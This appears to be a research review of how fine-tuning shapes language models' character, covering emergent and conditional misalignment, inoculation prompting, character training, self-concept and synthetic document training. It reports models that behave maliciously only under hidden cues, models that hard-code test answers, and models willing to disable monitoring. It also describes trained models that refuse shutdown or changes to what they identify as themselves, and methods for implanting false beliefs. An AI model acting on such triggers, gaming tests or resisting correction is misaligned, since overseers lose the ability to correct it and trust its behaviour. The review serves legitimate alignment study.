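Extra chat reduced misaligned answers under the Python instruction surprisingly little. When the share of insecure code fell from 90 to 20 percent, the average rate of these answers fell from 25.0 to 22.3 percent in GPT-4o and from 43.3 to 31.2 percent in GPT-4.1. Results varied considerably by question, and on some questions the models gave more misaligned answers at intermediate mixes than at higher shares of insecure code.

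The researchers suggest that a model can fit bad training data either by becoming worse in general or by learning to behave badly when certain cues appear. Helpful chat works against the general change, because a model that is malicious everywhere predicts kind answers poorly. It does much less against a model that is malicious only around code, since that model predicts both the chat and the bad data well. If this is right, the score that Kaczér and colleagues use has the same limitation, because it gives higher scores to chats that a broadly misaligned model predicts badly.

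In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had a language model write 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood, each with a dangerous ingredient or step, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. One dangerous recipe rubs baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, which are poisonous. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20 percent dangerous seafood recipes, then asked it general questions with and without a reference to the sea. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When the user wanted to make a quick buck, none of its answers were misaligned, but the rate rose to 4.3 percent when the user wanted to do so in the maritime industry. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, which had no references to the sea.

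This mix was an especially hard case for harmless data because every fish recipe in it was poisoned, so it had no examples of good behaviour involving fish. The separation was also less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisoned.

### Adding chat afterwards

A developer may discover the problem only after training and try to repair it with more chat. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chats. After 10,000 chats, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41 percent, or about ten of the 2,400 answers sampled across three training runs. The clearest failures came from two of the eight questions.

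The repair worked much better than mixing, even though the 6,000 insecure-code examples made up 37.5 percent of the repaired model's fine-tuning data, compared with 20 percent of the mix that produced the 22.3 percent rate. Training on good examples last may therefore matter more than their share of the data. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also used different training settings. The result may not hold for other models. GPT-4.1 still gave substantially more misaligned answers under the Python instruction after 10,000 chats, and DeepSeek-V3.1 kept some of the effect after about 43,000.

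A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, described by Dubiński and colleagues, found a similar gap in a more realistic setting. The models had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

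### What the two mixing studies support

The two studies are compatible. Kaczér and colleagues asked each of their eight general questions in three formats and pooled the answers, but they did not compare prompts with and without cues from the training data. They found that a little chat data greatly reduces malice in answers to general questions. A conditionally misaligned model could have produced the same figures, so the results do not show that the model kept its old character.

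Dubiński and colleagues show that a model can pass such tests and still have a malicious persona that certain prompts bring out. Mixing in ordinary chat still almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it made them less common when prompts triggered the persona. In the original experiment, with no chat in the data, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompts evoked coding. Reducing that to 22.3 percent by mixing in chat would be worthwhile, although the two experiments may not have used identical prompts.

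The experiments also used different models and somewhat different data, so the conditional effect may be weaker in the small Qwen models. They are most closely linked by a test on DeepSeek-V3.1, in which Dubiński and colleagues used bad security advice from the same collection as Kaczér and colleagues. After training on a mix of this advice and helpful chat, the model looked aligned on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when the researchers added "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner". Neither group used prompts like this to test a model trained on the selected chats, so the better selection method might also reduce the triggered behaviour.

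How much the remaining misalignment matters depends on how the model is used. A general chatbot with a little insecure code in its training data might rarely encounter the trigger, but a coding assistant would encounter it constantly, so general questions would be the wrong way to test the coding assistant.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can also change the requests in the bad data instead of adding good data. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

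One proposed explanation is that when the prompt tells the model to speak Spanish, the model can already predict the Spanish in the training data, so training does less to make it speak Spanish everywhere. The same idea explains why GPT-4o stayed well behaved after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Such prompts also reduced emergent misalignment. When the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant," models trained on insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to general questions, though they still learned to write insecure code.

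Whether a prompt gives protection depends on its meaning. A prompt that closely resembled a successful one, but did not mention flaws in the code, gave none. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

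Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reach similar conclusions with other models in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their datasets contains programs that pass the visible test by hard-coding its answer and fail on other inputs. Training with an added instruction to write that kind of program made the model cheat less and solve more problems correctly. Prompts that brought out more bad behaviour before training usually gave more protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Changing a single word, from "Behave as if" to "Respond as if", made one prompt much less effective in a test about flattering users who give wrong answers.

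Results also vary with the model. When Kaczér and colleagues trained on bad legal advice with an inoculation prompt, misaligned answers fell from 40.83 to 4.50 percent in their larger model, but only from 25.29 to 16.46 percent in the smaller one.

### How inoculated behaviour comes back

An inoculated model is likely to behave badly when given the inoculation prompt, because it behaved that way in training, but other prompts can have the same effect. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could still bring out misaligned answers in a model inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," which has no obvious connection to code or malice. Misalignment reached 31 percent under some of the system prompts they tried. The same harmless prompts did not bring out misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a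 version trained on secure code.

In their most extreme case, the training data mixed 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. Each of the 90 questions also asks for an unusual answer format. Models trained on this mix gave Hitler as their name 31 percent of the time when a question used that format. When training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character," most of the models almost never gave his name if tested without a system prompt. When tested with the inoculation prompt, they gave it nearly every time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, even though it means the opposite.

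Such triggers are hard to predict. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some training runs produced models that never claimed to be Hitler, and others produced models that did so 90 percent of the time. Another inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, gave a much narrower trigger, because the persona returned only under that prompt or close paraphrases.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a version of the method that introduces a special token during midtraining and later uses it to mark unsafe examples. Every tested prompt containing the token raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly put the model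 in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and this closeness predicts a trigger's strength better than any similarity in wording. A developer who knows the inoculation prompt might use this measure to search for dangerous triggers.

These results also make it harder to interpret successful inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites an argument by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke that a fixed prompt can tie any trait to the training context, including traits the prompt doesn't mention. A model may then seem to lack the trait only because the test doesn't resemble its training. The paper instead puts the unwanted trait in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is removed after training. This produced far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, although a variant that kept more of the desired behaviour lost some of that advantage.

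### The model's own answers and reasoning

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in their reinforcement learning runs, which seems at odds with the failures above. The results might differ because a model in reinforcement learning usually learns from answers it wrote itself, or because Anthropic's models reasoned before they answered. Dubiński and colleagues tested both possibilities with supervised fine-tuning.

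In the trivia experiments, GPT-4.1 benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. A finer comparison suggests that the benefit depends on how natural the answers are for the model. The researchers collected wrong trivia answers from five models and ranked them by how probable they were under the model being trained. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned responses 0.2 percent of the time when trained on the most probable answers and 8.7 percent when trained on the fourth most probable. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7 to 15.8 percent, so it also benefits when the data are close enough to what it would write.

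Training on the model's own answers led to even less misalignment when the requests gave a legitimate reason for the bad behaviour. After training on the insecure code requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to prompts resembling those requests 8.0 percent of the time if Claude had written the code, but never if GPT-4.1 had written it. For bad security advice, the rate was 11.6 percent after training on Qwen3-32B's answers and zero after training on GPT-4.1's own.

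When the requests didn't include the teaching purpose, GPT-4.1's own answers gave little protection. It was misaligned on 28.7 percent of ordinary questions after training on its own insecure code, compared with 57.7 percent after training on Claude's. Bad security advice showed the reverse, with 76.8 percent after training on its own advice and 56.3 percent after training on another model's. On-policy data seem to strengthen a harmless explanation already in the request, but they cannot replace one.

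The evidence on reasoning traces is weaker. After training on another model's wrong answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1 percent when the training data included that model's reasoning traces. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the traces give a reason for the wrong answers, such as that the user wants one. But the rate was still only 6.3 percent when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the answers and empty markers, so most of the reduction did not depend on the traces. They also describe the answers in this experiment as at least 20 words long and those behind the 18.4 percent figure as no more than eight, so length may account for much of the difference. Training on traces did not help Qwen3-32B, whose rate was 17.0 percent with them and 15 to 16 percent in the earlier tests without them.

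### Good examples in more settings

If chat protects a model mainly in settings that resemble chat, good examples in a wider range of settings should protect it more widely. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). Most of their training examples, such as technically precise but harmful financial advice, combined a useful trait with an unwanted one. Only 5 percent were clean, showing the useful trait alone.

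Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt before every example, so even examples of good behaviour follow a request for bad behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues inoculated only the mixed examples. They put various other prompts before the clean ones, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. They also repeated the clean examples enough to make up a quarter of the training data.

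In all six of their experiments, prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait produced it less often than they did after ordinary inoculation. This held even for types of prompt they had left out of training. Repeating the clean examples explains part of the gain, but repeating them just as often with the inoculation prompt in front gave a worse result. With the number of repeats held fixed, varied prompts also reduced the trait more than a single helpful-assistant prompt did, averaged over the six experiments.

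The content of the clean examples also matters. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on answers written in French and in capitals, and wanted it to learn only the French. Clean examples in ordinary English kept the model from writing in capitals, but it then hardly learned to speak French. Generic chat may similarly suppress an unwanted habit without teaching the desired one.

The method depends on finding examples that are clean. When the researchers let some mixed examples into the clean set, the unwanted trait appeared much more often, while inoculating a few clean examples by mistake did little damage. The researchers knew which examples were clean because they had built both versions of every answer, but a developer with real data would have to rely on a classifier.

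The model also still showed the trait when asked for it. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones weakened the trait roughly in proportion but did not remove it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not search systematically for other prompts that might bring the trait back.

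## Does training a model to describe itself steady its character?

Ordinary chat data shows a model how an assistant behaves but rarely describes the assistant itself. Developers can also train a model on first-person statements about its own values, habits and nature. They hope a model with a settled account of itself will show the same character in situations the training data never covered, and keep that character when a prompt or further training pushes it to change.

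Anthropic introduced this kind of training with Claude 3. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person. Some concerned values, such as telling people the truth even when they would rather hear something else, and others described what Claude is, for example that it has no body and cannot remember past conversations. Claude then wrote user messages relevant to a trait, answered each one several times with the traits in view, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used these rankings to train a preference model, which scores answers. The account gives no measurements, though it mentions that researchers had to check closely how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

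### A public recipe

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of such a method. They trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt 11 personas. Most of these are styles, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three have more to do with values: a loving persona, one that tells people hard truths for the good of humanity, and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful advice.

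The first step is to write a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The constitution for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The second step is preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a set of requests in character. Its answers serve as the better responses, and the small model's answers to the same requests, generated without the constitution, serve as the worse ones. Some requests are general, and others are designed to bring out a particular trait. The training examples don't include the constitution and total about 6 million tokens per persona.

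In the third step, the model from step two writes about itself. With the constitution in its context, it responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself or a letter to an older version of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then remove the constitution and fine-tune the model on all 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens in total.

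The nonchalant version of Llama, for example, wrote a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and listed eight principles it lives by. The conversations vary more in their prose than these reflections. In one, two sarcastic copies gave a detailed analysis of watching paint dry.

### Testing how deep the character goes

Because self-reports are unreliable, Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model chooses to display. They named two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, told the model to adopt one without revealing which, and had GLM 4.5 Air guess the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to rate each trait, much as chess players are rated from their games. Character training raised the ratings of traits that fit the constitution and lowered those of opposite traits, although the constitutions describe only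 desired behaviour. It also made the three models more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. But GLM 4.5 Air had also written the training answers, so it was partly judging imitations of its own writing, and the researchers acknowledge a risk of circularity.

The researchers' main test of depth was to tell a model to drop its persona, as an actor would drop a part. A persona that had become the model's default should survive that instruction. They gave each model 500 ordinary prompts with added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY," and a small classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. When the persona came only from a system prompt, the model often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. The trained models stayed in character most reliably on average, and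 those that completed all three training steps did better than those that stopped after preference training.

A drawback of this kind of robustness is that a model that stays sarcastic ignores some added instructions that a user might reasonably give, such as to use a neutral tone.

A second test started a conversation with an ordinary answer from the original model and then asked the trained model to "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier identifies every persona correctly. It also gives the share of comparisons in which a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of the model with preference training alone.

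| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1, with introspective data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judged more coherent with introspective data | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The paper's examples suggest what the introspective step changed. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about winter snow, and so did the humorous version after preference training. The humorous version joked only after the introspective step, when it wrote about thoughts that pop like popcorn.

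Introspective data clearly helped on these tests, but self-description may not be the reason. The third step more than doubles the training and exposes the model to the constitution's content a second time. The preference data contain only single exchanges, so the conversations in the third step may help by teaching the model to stay in character over several turns. A fairer comparison would replace the introspective data with the same amount of ordinary in-character chat, including some long conversations.

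Maiya and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism. They speculate that a model which writes about itself learns details of its character that the constitution left out, and they suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the data to find out. Lambert, a co-author, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that a character is easy to imprint and that the hard part is making data that match the developer's intentions.

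### Side effects on other traits

*Open Character Training* reports some results that suggest unintended changes. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 54.7 percent to 47.4 percent with the loving persona and to 47.9 percent with the one meant to tell hard truths. The same personas changed the other two models' scores by about three percentage points or less.

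A 2026 paper, *Side Effects of Character Training*, looks for such changes systematically. It takes 11 character-trained versions of Qwen from the same project and scores each of them on all 11 constitutions. The scoring method is *EigenBench* (2025), whose developers had already tried it on the loving version of Llama. Models respond to moral dilemmas, and other models judge which of two responses better fits a constitution, without knowing who wrote them. Judges that themselves score well on the constitution count for more. If t is a model's share of the judges' total trust and N is the number of models, its rating is

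1500 + 400 · log₁₀(N · t)

so a gain of 120 points means that a model's share of trust has doubled.

On average, training on a constitution raised a model's rating on that constitution by 156 points. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for goodness, a constitution about candour and ethics. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered the goodness rating. The paper's explanation is that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so its goodness rating had little room to rise and could easily fall. If so, character training, like other further training, can weaken the values a model already has.

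Training a model to be sarcastic had the most striking side effect. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, while the model trained to be malicious scored 115 above it. The malicious model was also among the highest scorers on sarcasm. In a separate test, three models with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical, financial or sports advice scored higher on sarcasm and lower on goodness than the original model.

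However, the judges may have mistaken tone for intent. In one dilemma, another AI offers to help a traffic-control system hide its growing powers from city officials. The sarcastic model begins its answer by mocking the idea as a way to become "an autonomous traffic dictator". That sounds more like an objection than consent, even if its contempt fits the constitution's description of a hostile assistant. According to the paper, models that score well on misalignment may be poor judges, and the method gives their opinions extra weight.

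Giving the original Qwen a constitution as a system prompt had different effects. A sarcastic prompt did not raise its misalignment rating, and a malicious prompt even raised its goodness rating, because the model declined to act maliciously. Among the trained models, a loving prompt removed most of the malice from the malicious one, while malicious or sarcastic prompts hardly changed the loving one. The paper presents this as good news for safety. However, it covers one small model that already had safety training, so the loving character may have been robust because it was close to the original one.

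In ratings taken during training on the loving constitution, most of the gain came early in preference training, before the model had written anything about itself. The introspective step then raised the rating to its highest point. For this persona at least, the character came mostly from examples of in-character answers, and self-description added to it. The side effects are harder to attribute to a step, because the paper's main text says that the 11 models had been through the full method, while its appendix says that they came from the end of preference training.

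### What follows from a statement about the self

In Open Character Training, the self-descriptions repeat values that the model has already practised. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested self-descriptions without values. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. In one version, "I" refers to the model's weights, the exact set of trained numbers. In others, it refers to the process now running, the whole model family, the model's goal, or its preferences. The answers also explain what would count as the end of that self. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a preference, intention or value judgement, or claimed consciousness, and had another model check the result.

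They then described a maintainer who wants to end one of these five things without changing the others or reducing performance. In a second scenario, the model had to choose three of the five to carry over to a new deployment. The table shows the average change from the original models across all five, in percentage points.

| Model trained to identify with | Refuses the change that ends it | Ranks it first to carry over |
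|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | +74 |
| The running process | +52 | +45 |
| Its model family | +27 | +55 |
| Its goal | +8 | +46 |
| Its preferences | +24 | +4 |

(A running process cannot move to a new deployment and a family does not depend on one, so the second scenario offered the stored conversation and an archive of earlier versions instead.)

Each model refused more often to change what it had learned to call itself, and in 14 of 20 comparisons it refused less often to change something else. This pattern is convincing because neither fine-tuning in general nor a general rise in self-protection would produce it. The training data did include statements about when the self "ends", and the models had probably already learned from human writing to resist endings, so a new fact about the self was enough to redirect that attitude.

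The same descriptions could also make a model easier to replace with an identical copy. The models that identified with their weights approved of a shutdown 74 percent of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18 percent if the replacement was an unrelated model. The original models approved 47 percent of the time in the first case and 58 percent in the second. The models that identified with their weights also approved of making an extra copy of themselves that served no purpose 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the original models. Although the models were only choosing between written options, a developer who adds statements about a model's identity to its training data may also change how it responds to being modified or shut down.

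In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pick up a view of itself that the training text hardly ever states. They borrowed a theory from cognitive therapy that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react to events. For each of six such beliefs, including that one is incapable, worthless or lovable, they wrote a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who holds that belief. Words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions.

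The researchers trained ten open models on each set, then gave them a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question offers six replies, one for each belief, and the model's choice is the reply it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. On kinds of questions unlike the training data, such as how one copes or explains events, the models chose the trained belief between 31 and 41 percent of the time, up from 16.7 percent before training. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce this shift.

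The effect also extended to tasks unrelated to feelings. When asked factual questions that they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who feels capable. At most 0.1 percent of their answers to the usual questions about emergent misalignment were misaligned, so they did not become malicious. These results fit Betley and colleagues' explanation for the effects of training on insecure code, that a model learns what its training responses imply about whoever would write them.

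Wu and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the model speaks for itself. They presented the same sentences in four forms: the model's own replies, the thoughts of a person called Sam, a thought record kept by the model, and examples in a therapy worksheet. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift towards the trained belief was 22.0 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 for Sam's thoughts, 13.8 for the thought record and 11.2 for the worksheet. Two other models showed the same order. Because the sentences were identical, these differences are unusually clear evidence that format matters. The word "I" cannot explain the order, since the thought record is in the first person and had less effect than Sam's thoughts. Replying in conversation appears to matter more, although the worksheet still produced about half as large a shift as the model's own replies.

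### Self-reports as protection against harmful training

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examine whether self-description also preserves a character that a model already has. They worked with GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. They first asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. The original models gave one or two distinct answers. After most kinds of harmful training, the models gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment breaks up a model's existing character instead of giving it a coherent evil one.

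If so, reminding the model who it is during harmful training might help. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are harmless but still produce emergent misalignment. They mixed in GPT-4.1's answers to questions about itself, using prompts from *The Consciousness Cluster*, a 2026 paper by Chua and colleagues on models that claim to be conscious. They measured misalignment as the average of four scores: errors on TruthfulQA, misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, willingness to disable monitoring in one staged scenario, and willingness to frame a colleague in another.

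Self-reports reduced this average more than ordinary helpful chat did, and more than the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Self-reports and inoculation improved largely different scores, and using both worked best. The combination also reduced the misalignment that returns under related system prompts, including the "truth-seeking" prompt that had brought it back in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. The model still learned the unpopular tastes, though less strongly. However, the largest share of self-reports made the training set 50% larger, while inoculation adds no data.

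The choice of dataset may have favoured self-reports. A question about which art the model likes is already a question about the model, so the added self-reports resemble the harmful examples much more than general chat does. The experiments with ordinary chat showed that good examples protect best in settings similar to those of the bad examples. The advantage might therefore come from this similarity rather than from self-description itself.

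The result on insecure code fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still said correctly who it was, and self-reports protected it less well. Tagade and colleagues argue that there is less for self-description to repair when the model's identity is intact. But insecure code also resembles a self-report much less than a statement of taste does, and with only two datasets to compare, either explanation could be right. The model's identity was also less intact than it seemed, because its answers became unstable when the researchers told it to respond in a Python string.

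*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes from nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general, and that first-person wording makes them more flattering but no more specific to the model. If this is true of GPT-4.1's self-reports, mixing them into the training data mainly trains the model on the standard assistant persona. That could still protect a model whose character is close to the standard one, but it would be less useful for preserving an unusual trait that a developer had deliberately instilled.

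### Training a model to recognise its own writing

Tagade and colleagues also tried a form of self-knowledge that doesn't involve values. They showed a model a news article with two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude 2.1, and asked which it had written, with only "1" or "2" as the answer. Harmful training had usually reduced the models' accuracy on this task to about chance, so the researchers wondered whether training on the task would restore or protect the models' character.

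They compared 2,000 self-recognition examples with equal-sized sets of correct financial answers, correct medical answers and general-knowledge questions. In the reversal experiments, they trained the models on one of these sets after the harmful training. For GPT-4.1, every set reduced the average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. In Qwen, self-recognition was the least effective of the four. In Seed-OSS, it worked better than general knowledge but no better than the correct financial or medical answers.

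Reversing the misalignment seems to depend on repairing an ability that the harmful training damaged. Training Qwen on another harmless task, counting words, reduced misalignment in the two cases where harmful training had made the model worse at counting. It had no effect after training on bad medical advice, which had made the model better at counting.

In the prevention experiments, the harmless training came first, and self-recognition did somewhat better. For GPT-4.1, it was the only set that improved all four scores. Correct financial and medical answers reduced the model's willingness to disable monitoring but worsened its TruthfulQA score. In Qwen, those two sets made the misalignment from risky financial advice worse than it was with no protection. Self-recognition gave the best or nearly the best protection in most cases and never did substantial harm, although correct medical answers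 protected Seed-OSS better against risky financial advice. With three models and five training runs per condition, this result has broader support than the one for self-reports, but the advantage is modest.

It is less clear that self-knowledge is responsible. A model could solve the task by learning to spot the style of Claude 2.1, an old model by 2026, without learning anything about itself. Tagade and colleagues accept this and claim only that the training works.

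Their better evidence that identity plays a role comes from an experiment that used the same summaries and the same question, but set the correct answer at random, regardless of which summary the model had written. Training on these random labels increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed-OSS, whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version of GPT-4.1 trained this way. The researchers take this as a sign of severe misalignment, though a rejection does not show what the model would have done. Random labels also teach a model to answer wrongly about half the time, and Dubiński and colleagues found that wrong answers to trivia questions can cause misalignment on their own. Training with random labels on an unrelated task, such as picking the longer summary, would show whether the confusion about identity matters.

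### When self-description spreads the wrong character

Another experiment suggests that a clear identity doesn't always protect a model. Qwen's standard setup includes a system prompt that tells the model it is Qwen. When Tagade and colleagues removed this prompt during harmful training, misalignment fell for all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. They suggest that harmful training needs a coherent character to act on, which would make a well-defined assistant more vulnerable. Conditional misalignment is a simpler explanation. If the tests used the standard prompt, the model may have misbehaved less because the context differed from that of its harmful training.

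Self-reports can also carry misalignment from one model to another. Tagade and colleagues took the GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, collected its answers to the same questions about itself, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on those answers alone. The copy became slightly more misaligned overall than the model that wrote them. It did worse in the two staged scenarios but sounded less misaligned when answering questions. Training on self-reports from the original GPT-4.1 had no such effect. The researchers relate this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even when the text never mentions them.

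This is the strongest sign in the paper that self-descriptions instil character, because the fresh copy was trained on no other harmful data. It also suggests that training on self-reports from a well-behaved model may stabilise its character by teaching it again while the harmful examples teach something else. If so, the protection depends on the character of the model that wrote the self-reports, and a developer who collected them from a damaged model would make matters worse. This account does not explain why self-recognition training also protects a model, since an answer of "1" or "2" describes no character, and that effect still lacks a good explanation.

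## Do documents about a model teach values better than conversations?

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on documents written about it, whereas self-reports train it to describe itself in conversation. Anthropic uses SDF for Claude, basing the documents on Claude's constitution. Most of the documents contain no user or request, so it isn't obvious why they should change how a model treats people, or why a developer would choose them over examples of good conversations.

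### Turning a constitution into documents

Kutasov and colleagues use Claude to write the documents in several steps. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then splits each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. For each of several thousand subtypes, it reads the constitution and drafts several documents at once, which makes them more varied. A fresh copy of Claude then reviews and rewrites each draft. Finally, the researchers score the documents for consistency with the constitution and keep only those that score well.

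The documents are meant to resemble text that might have appeared in the pretraining data of a model that already fits the constitution. Some criticise the constitution or take no side, but any words they attribute to Claude must agree with it, because the model could learn from a bad example that it behaves that way. They also avoid dates, well-known people and detailed claims about the outside world, since the model could learn invented details as true.

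The most effective documents either imitated web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The researchers think free discussion lets the model explore the details instead of treating the constitution as a set of orders.

### Why a description might change behaviour

An early experiment showed that a model can act on a description it has only read. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, each reworded 300 times. One description said that the Pangolin chatbot answers every question in German. When the researchers prompted a model as Pangolin, without mentioning German, it could answer in German. Larger models did better. This ability is called out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses information from its training that is absent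 from the prompt.

Training a model to behave a certain way can also change how it describes itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a study in which models trained to pick risky options could then describe themselves as risky. If a model's behavior and self-description are this closely connected, documents about Claude might change how it behaves when it answers as Claude.

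Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its pretraining text led it to expect of an AI. A staged scenario about a shutdown and an affair reads like the start of a thriller, and science fiction has many badly behaved AIs. To test this, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 other names in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often than it did as Claude. The name clearly matters, but the test cannot show that the worse behaviour comes from science fiction.

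### How deeply implanted beliefs hold

A model might repeat what it has read without believing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The false facts included cakes baking at 450°F instead of 350°F and gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they used 40,000 documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

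A belief counted as deep if it passed three kinds of test. The model had to use the fact in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It had to keep the belief when challenged, and its internal activations for the false statement had to resemble its activations for true statements.

A persuasive system prompt also made the model use a false fact in related tasks, but the model often dropped the belief when challenged, whereas it usually kept beliefs it had learned from documents. Telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense weakened those beliefs only slightly, and longer reasoning had almost no effect.

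Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A stricter analysis of the activations could separate most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, confirm the advantage of training on documents over prompting in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on documents about thousands of facts so that it would treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge. It still abandoned a fact more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about that one fact.

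Slocum and colleagues found that stating the fact clearly and consistently in the documents helped a good deal, while realism helped much less and the apparent credibility of the people in the documents made no difference. More variety had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on tests of indirect consequences, which supports Anthropic's effort to produce thousands of document subtypes. Models usually began to show the beliefs after 1 to 5 million tokens.

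These results are about facts, and Slocum and colleagues say that beliefs about what is right may behave differently. "Claude doesn't deceive people" is a factual claim about Claude, and a model could believe it and still deceive someone. If the results carry over to values, documents should work best when they describe a character the model already finds plausible.

### The same content in two formats

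Anthropic's matched comparison is the most direct test of documents against chat. Kutasov and colleagues made several sets of documents with different framings, such as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to do, and what Claude prefers. Claude turned each document into a chat by writing a user question that the document, lightly reworded, would answer. The researchers trained separate models on the documents and on the chats.

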